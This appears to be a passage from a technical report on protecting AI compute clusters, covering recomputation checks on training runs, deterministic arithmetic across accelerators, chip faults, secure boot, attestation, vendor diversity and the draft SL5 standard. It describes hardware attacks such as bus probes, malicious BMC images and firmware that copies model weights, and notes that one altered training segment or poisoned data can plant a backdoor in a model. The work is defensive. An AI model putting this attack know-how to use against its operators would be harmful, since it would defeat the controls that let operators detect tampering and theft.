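2. Store a hash of every checkpoint and every batch of data where the training machines can't change it.
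3. Choose segments at random after the run has finished.
4. Load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment on another machine and repeat the steps.
5. Compare the result with the next stored checkpoint.

If honest results are not identical, the comparison needs a tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) calculates the error by dividing the difference between the two final sets of weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 2 and the results differ by 0.01, the error is 0.5%. The checker sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own honest run.

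Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the operator repeats 10, which costs about 1% of the original computing. If one segment is altered, the probability of missing it is

999/1,000 × 998/999 × … × 990/991 = 990/1,000

so the operator finds it with a probability of 1%. If 100 segments are altered, the probability rises to about 65%.

Altering one training segment affects all later weights, but recomputing the later segments won't reveal the change, because they start from the altered checkpoint and continue correctly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points can create a backdoor, so one altered segment may be enough for an attacker.

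Repeating the whole run would reveal the alteration because the final hash would differ. Repeating the main training of a large model is rarely affordable, but fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, usually takes much less computing. It therefore seems sensible to repeat all of the fine-tuning but only a sample of the main run.

#### Choosing suspicious steps

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random sampling by checking more of the training steps with unusual changes in the weights or in the loss, a measure of the model's error. In 200-step runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

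In tests on a smaller model, the method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change. When all the skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group, the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the alterations, which a real auditor would not have. An attacker who knows the method can try to make the altered steps look ordinary, so most of the sample should remain random.

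#### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If two complete runs disagree, the operator can find the cause without a third run. In Verde, the search works like this:

1. Both machines submit the hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. Both machines repeat the segment before that checkpoint and save checkpoints more often. They continue until they reach the first training step with different results.
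3. For this step, they list hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The first difference identifies the disputed operation.
4. The referee checks the inputs and, if necessary, repeats the operation to see which machine was right.

With 20 checkpoints in each round, the machines repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

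#### Getting identical results from different accelerators

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that made training produce identical weights on three NVIDIA GPU models (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The training machine calculates with extra precision, rounds after each layer and records which way it rounded in doubtful cases. The checker then rounds those cases the same way. The method worked for training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning GPT-2, with 117 million.

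With the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is a larger problem. The compressed record takes at least 91 MB per step for ResNet-50, or about 7 TB over the 100 passes through its training data. The checker needs only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. A dishonest trainer could also choose some roundings deliberately. Srivastava and colleagues think this would give the trainer little influence over the model but leave the question open.

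Gensyn's RepOps, the software library behind Verde, instead makes every accelerator add numbers in the same order. This removes the need to record roundings, but makes the computation slower.

| Task | NVIDIA accelerator | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
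| Running Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Training Llama-1B twice with RepOps on the A100 would take about 3.3 times as much compute as one ordinary run. The extra compute is justified only if the operator needs identical results from different types of accelerator, because accelerators of the same type can often produce them with ordinary software. The 2025 version of RepOps also worked only on single GPUs and in the 32-bit format FP32.

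Gensyn has since removed the restriction to single GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on a cluster. They report that anyone can repeat a single training step and get identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs, or x86 or Arm CPUs. This is the most direct solution so far to comparing results across hardware from different makers, although the list does not include accelerators from AMD, Google or Amazon.

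One consumer machine cannot repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Someone would need to assign the steps, because if volunteers chose at random and made as many checks as there were steps, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked.

Proofs of training are much slower than any of these methods. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof that took 22 minutes for one training step of a small image model. Their own method took about six seconds to run and check a comparable step.

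### Innocent mismatches

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. *OVIG* (2026) applies the sampling calculation to honest training runs, in which rounding pushes some segments past the tolerance. The same reasoning holds for inference. If a check wrongly rejects one honest result in 1,000, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of producing at least one false alarm and produce about three on average.

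Software can cause mismatches even on a single machine. Lim and Yong repeated the same calculations on one GPU model and found that the results differed in 4 of 20 comparisons. They attributed the differences to the order of the arithmetic but did not identify the responsible kernel.

A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, perhaps because of a manufacturing defect or ageing. This is called silent data corruption, and Google and Meta have both described it in their data centres. The rate depends on the chips and the work they do, so each operator should measure its own. If one accelerator in 1,000 had such a fault, a cluster of 8,000 would contain about eight faulty ones. An operator that treated every mismatch as an attack would then spend much of its time investigating defective chips.

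To find the cause, the operator can take these steps:

1. Stop giving the machine new work, but do not restart it yet, because a restart may erase malicious code from memory. Save the inputs, both results and the configuration.
2. Rule out a wrong configuration, then repeat the job several times on the suspect accelerator and on two others.
3. Run calculations with known answers on the suspect accelerator, at different loads and temperatures.
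4. Search the records for similar mismatches on other machines, especially those with the same firmware or from the same delivery.
5. Check the machine's firmware reports and seals, and recompute its recent important results.

| What the repeats show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Small differences that change from run to run, on every machine | Software that adds numbers in a varying order |
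| Occasional large errors on one accelerator, for unrelated inputs | A faulty chip |
| The same error on several machines, only for certain inputs | A software bug or tampering |
| An error that nobody can reproduce | A passing fault, or an attacker who has removed the alteration |

These patterns are not conclusive, because a faulty chip may fail only on certain numbers and a careful attacker could imitate a faulty chip. The operator should take the accelerator out of service in either case. The cause matters mainly for deciding whether to inspect the rest of the fleet.

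### What recomputation cannot see

Copying the weights does not change any result, so recomputation cannot detect theft.

Altered inputs also pass the check if both machines use them. If an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data before the operator records its hash, an honest repeat will produce the same harmful model. Xia and colleagues exclude this attack from what their method can detect. A hash of the finished model doesn't help, because it only identifies the file. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that it reveals nothing about how someone trained the model. The operator has to separately protect the data and check where it came from.

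If both machines share a fault, their wrong results can agree. The fault could be a trojan in every chip of one model, a compiler bug or a compromised update to a common library. Arun and colleagues give the example of two supposedly independent providers that rent from the same data centre. Increasing the sample from 1% to 100% does not help against such a common-mode failure, because every comparison still passes.

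Recomputation can also miss changes made after the calculation. If the server records the correct answer and an altered network card changes it on the way to the user, the recomputed answer will still match the server's record. To detect the change, the operator has to compare the recomputed answer with the one the user received.

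## Testing the four controls against the same attacks on one cluster

Secure boot, attestation, a second vendor and recomputation each fail against some attacks, so an operator needs to know where one control covers a gap in another. The operator can find out by working through the same seven attacks on one example cluster that uses all four.

### The example cluster

The cluster is fictional. Its values come from published figures where they exist, and the rest are assumptions.

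| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each | Assumption, modelled on the DGX B200 |
| Purchase price | $170 million | IDC's average price for a GPU server; eight-GPU servers cost more |
| Vendors | 750 servers from one, 250 from another with different accelerators | Assumption |
| Work | Half training, half answering 10 million requests a day | Assumption |
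| Average request | 5,400 tokens in, 600 tokens out | Average that Cankaya cites |
| Model | 1 TB of weights, on both vendors' servers | Assumption |
| Start-up | One operating-system image, loaded over a separate network | Assumption |
| Building | Guarded, but a technician can open a server alone | Assumption |
| Recomputation | A random 1% of the work, on the other vendor's hardware | Assumption |

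Each server has a discrete TPM, and a verifier checks the TPM's measurements before the server joins a job. The cluster can supply about 70 million accelerator-hours a year (8,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours).

### Seven attacks

In the table, "prevents" means the attack fails, "reveals" means the operator can discover it, and "limits" means it reaches one vendor's servers but not the other's. The attestation column includes signed reports from devices as well as the TPM's quote.

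| Attack | Secure boot | Attestation | Two vendors | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder plants an old signed bootloader | Prevents, if the operator has revoked the bootloader or its signer | Reveals, if the verifier requires exact hashes and no longer accepts the old one | No effect, because both run the same bootloader | Reveals only wrong results |
| Code injected during network boot | No effect | Unreliable, because the code can falsify later measurements | Limits, if each firmware build needs its own attack | Reveals only wrong results |
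| Malicious BMC image | No effect, though the BMC's own signature check may prevent it | Reveals, if the BMC measures all its firmware at every start | Limits, if the BMC firmware differs | Reveals only wrong results |
| Part added in transit | Prevents only an unsigned start-up driver on the part | Reveals, if the part identifies itself and the platform certificate covers that type of part | Limits, if the attacker reaches only one vendor's deliveries | Reveals only wrong results |
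| Technician with a bus probe | No effect | No effect, and the probe may defeat it | No effect | Reveals only wrong results |
| Accelerator that alters rare outputs | No effect | Reveals altered firmware, but not a trojan in the circuits | Limits | Reveals, if the sample includes an altered output and the checking hardware differs |
| Device firmware that copies weights | No effect, though the device's own signature check may prevent it | Reveals, if the device measures that firmware and it differs from the maker's reference values | No benefit, and more risk if both vendors' servers hold the weights | No effect |

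Only the old bootloader faces two controls that both work well. None of the four stops the technician with the probe.

#### Network boot

Secure boot and attestation can fail together here because both depend on the firmware that the malicious code takes over. If the attacker disables signature checks but doesn't falsify the later measurements, the verifier will detect an unapproved operating system.

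Once a fix exists, the verifier can still exclude every server running the old firmware, attacked or not, except those whose firmware an attacker has already replaced.

#### The BMC

A malicious BMC image can do more damage than its row shows, because in servers where the BMC checks the host's boot firmware, it can also make the TPM's measurements worthless. The verifier should therefore check the BMC's report first and reject the server if that report is missing.

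#### The bus probe

If the probe can change traffic on the TPM's connection, the TPM may produce a genuine quote for a start-up that never happened. A probe on the memory bus can similarly undermine confidential-computing reports. Buying from a second vendor doesn't help, because the same technician can open both vendors' servers.

#### Rare wrong outputs

Suppose a trojan alters one answer in a million, which is ten answers a day on this cluster. Recomputing 1% of requests gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of catching at least one altered answer each day, or about 10%. Over 30 days, the chance rises to about 95%. If the attacker needs only five altered answers in total, the chance of catching any is about 5%.

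These figures assume that the check detects every altered answer. It may not, because untampered results also differ between the two vendors' accelerators, and the operator would first have to measure by how much. Recomputing on the same accelerator model would avoid this problem but could not reveal a trojan present in every chip of that model.

#### Copied weights

If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, chance that at least one of two will be. A second vendor therefore nearly doubles the risk of theft when both hold the weights. Keeping the weights on one vendor's servers avoids this, but then the other vendor's servers cannot recompute the results. For each model, an operator has to decide whether preventing theft or checking results matters more. If the weights are already public, recomputing on both vendors' servers is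 the obvious choice.

### What the controls cost

There is no published price for running all four controls together. The ranges below combine the figures for each control, and several of those figures use assumed rates.

| Control | Staff time | Computing and equipment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | About 3 to 10 working days to change the keys; no figure for signing updates | 9,200 to 10,700 accelerator-hours per firmware release | Roughly 6 to 10 weeks' wait for HPE's fix to the network-boot flaw |
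| Attestation | 1 to 2 weeks to build the device inventory; no figure for maintaining reference values | Almost none to 350,000 accelerator-hours a year, depending on false alarms | Under a second to detect a violation in one test |
| Two vendors | 8 to 13 person-years over four years | $5.1 million in lost discounts | Possibly slower deliveries; no figure |
| Recomputing 1% | No figure | 500,000 to 700,000 accelerator-hours a year, or about ten extra servers ($1.7 million) | None before use, but errors come to light later |

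For secure boot, the lower staff figure is for changing the keys with a script, and the higher one is for changing every key by hand. The lower computing figure covers NVIDIA's update time for the processor tray, and the higher one adds the GPU tray.

The high figure for attestation comes from extending the earlier example of hourly checks to a full year, which gives about 88 false alarms and a loss of 0.5% of the cluster's capacity. Checking servers only before they join a job avoids nearly all of this loss.

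The lower staff figure for buying from two vendors covers a second server brand with the same accelerators, and the higher one adds a year of porting by five engineers. Including the lost discounts, the total is $7.5 million to $9.5 million, about 4–6% of the purchase price.

The recomputation figure is a range because checking existing text can take less work than generating it. At the high end of that range, with four firmware releases a year, secure boot, attestation and the 1% sample together use about 1.6% of the cluster's capacity. The computing therefore costs little compared with the staff for a second vendor.

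An operator that wants a second vendor only for recomputation can buy the ten checking servers from it. With the same porting and staffing costs, this comes to about $6.1 million, compared with $11.2 million for splitting the fleet and adding ten servers for the sample. But ten servers can't keep the service running if an attack disables the first vendor's machines.

### How the controls depend on each other

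Attestation can expose a program that secure boot wrongly accepts, such as the old bootloader, but only if the verifier's rules are stricter than secure boot's.

Attestation also depends on what the operator bought. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the vendor has to endorse each device's identity before shipping. The verifier can then use its hardware policy to check whether an approved vendor made the device, whether the supply chain handled it correctly and whether it is in the right data centre. An operator that buys accelerators without such an identity can't later create one that proves who made them.

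Recomputing a result on a second brand of server helps only if the two brands use different accelerators, because servers with the same accelerator can produce the same wrong answer. Emulation is an alternative, but so far only for a small language model.

A compromised server can also misreport the configuration that the checker needs. Attestation can confirm which software the server started, but it does not record the batch size of each request. If one administrator account controls both fleets, the verifier, and the checking machines, an intruder who takes over that account can defeat several controls at once.

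### What to adopt first

The order depends on which attacks the operator expects. The first three attacks can come from an intruder on the network, while the others need physical access or influence over a supplier. Experts rated compromising the hardware supply chain as much harder for weaker attackers, so a small operator should deal with the remote attacks first.

#### A small operator

1. Put the BMCs on their own network, give each its own password and install current firmware. This isn't one of the four controls, but attackers already exploit BMCs, and a compromised BMC can undermine attestation.
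2. Turn on secure boot, update the revocation list and remove Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate.
3. Attest each server before it joins a job, using exact hashes for its start-up programs. Release the key for the weights only to servers that pass.
4. At the next purchase, ask for signed firmware reports from every device and a platform certificate that covers the accelerators. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes an information sheet that operators can use to prepare questions for vendors. It treats hardware as one of six parts of the AI supply chain.
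5. Regularly repeat a few jobs on another accelerator of the same model. This will probably find more faulty chips than attackers, but it costs little.

Adding a second accelerator vendor should wait. In the earlier 50-server example, it added 55% to the cost of the servers, and that money would do more good if spent on extra staff to keep firmware current.

#### An operator facing a capable state

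A state can use all seven attacks, including the easy ones, so this operator also needs everything on the small operator's list. The harder measures take much longer to arrange, so the list below is ordered by when to start each one.

1. Put security features into the contracts for the next accelerators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that these features take years to develop and must be in the design before the chip maker finalises it.
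2. Stop anyone from opening a server alone. Add seals, cameras and cover sensors, and inspect new hardware before use.
3. Replace Microsoft's certificates with the operator's own keys, and extend attestation to every accelerator, network card and BMC.
4. Limit how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.
5. Recompute all safety tests and fine-tuning on different hardware, along with a random sample of other work.
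6. Split the fleet between vendors only if some of the service has to survive an attack on one of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a similar sequence in their benchmarks for protecting research ideas. Against OC3 attackers, they introduce periodic inspection of sensitive devices, including firmware audits and sometimes disassembly. Against OC4, they add independent verification of the hardware supply chain and tamper sensors on server racks. They don't call for dividing up the supply chain until OC5, where it reduces the risk of related failures. They advise organisations that may need the higher levels to start planning supply-chain verification now.

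### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to defend themselves against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, so Thiergart and colleagues have not necessarily rejected the controls it leaves out. The draft contains no cost estimates.

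| Control | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and run only signed code |
| Attestation | Accelerators prove their identity and firmware without relying on the host, and authenticate each other before exchanging data |
| Several vendors | Diverse suppliers for critical components "where feasible"; two suppliers are compulsory only for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites |
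| Recomputation | Nothing |

Thiergart and colleagues require more of the accelerator than the example cluster provides. They want the accelerator itself to keep the host out of its protected memory, even when an attacker fully controls the host. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, relies on a protected environment in the host processor for this. A cluster of DGX B200 servers would therefore not meet the requirement. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

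Before accepting a delivery, the operator has to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. These are good tests of the security features, but an accelerator with a trojan that doesn't affect those features would still pass. For critical components, the draft also calls for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Inspection might find a silent chip that someone added in transit, which a platform certificate would miss.

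Personnel rules protect against the technician better than any of the four controls. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times. Anyone without the highest of five clearance levels, including vendors' staff, needs a continuous escort. Under these rules, a technician could use a bus probe only if someone helped or the escort wasn't paying attention.

The draft's position on vendor diversity fits the results for the example cluster. It requires the two encryptors to come from different suppliers. The benefit is clearest there because the encryptors stand in series, so if one has a flaw, the other still encrypts the traffic. Splitting a fleet of servers between vendors provides no such second layer. The draft also reproduces NIST's warning that the complexity added by diversity may lead to mistakes.

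The lack of a recomputation requirement is harder to justify for an operator worried about wrong results. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism, yet they rely mainly on the chip maker's own anti-tamper measures. An operator can't easily confirm that those measures worked, but can check the chip's results directly by recomputing them on different hardware. A later version should probably require recomputation at least for safety tests.

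#### A limit on outgoing data

Once malicious firmware carries a valid signature, the four controls protect least well against copying the weights. The draft proposes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. Copying the weights then takes too long to be useful, even if nobody notices the theft.

The example cluster sends out 10 million answers of 600 tokens a day, or 24 GB at an assumed four bytes per token. If the limit were exactly 24 GB a day, a thief would need about 42 days to send out the 1 TB model, and would have to block every real answer. A thief who used a tenth of the limit would need more than a year. With 100 million requests a day, however, the limit would have to be ten times higher, and a thief could send out the whole model in about four days.

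The method therefore suits a large model with little output better than a busy public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the necessary output. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before anything leaves the protected servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction.

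#### How far away this is

In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, though this may now be out of date. She also said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so companies would need other controls to compensate for parts they could not fully trust. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that the necessary measures could take five years to deploy, which would be until 2029, the end of the task force's target period.

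### The "high" and "medium" ratings

Besides rating secure boot with attestation "high" and vendor diversity "medium", AATMF rates physical security "high" and confidential computing "medium". The publisher is snailsploit, a small independent research group, according to AATMF's *About · the framework & the group*. Its published method scores attacks and gives no way to rate defences:

Risk = (L × I × E) ÷ 6 × (D ÷ 6) × R × C

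L is the likelihood of success, I the impact, E the ease of the attack, D the difficulty of detecting it and R the difficulty of recovery. Each runs from 1 to 5. C, the economic cost, runs from 0.5 to 2. The highest possible score is therefore

(5 × 5 × 5) ÷ 6 × (5 ÷ 6) × 5 × 2 ≈ 174

AATMF gives hardware supply-chain attacks a score of 260, which this formula cannot produce. Its "high" risk level starts at 200 and "critical" at 250, so no attack could reach either level under the formula. The ratings of the controls are probably best read as the opinion of two experienced security researchers.

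As opinions, the ratings are only partly convincing. "High" is reasonable for secure boot and attestation against altered drivers and firmware, but the AATMF entry also covers trojans added during chip fabrication, which neither control detects. "Medium" is fair for vendor diversity if the aim is to keep a service running, but too generous if the aim is to protect weights. The "high" rating for physical security fits the seven attacks best, because restricting who can open a server is the main defence against the bus probe.
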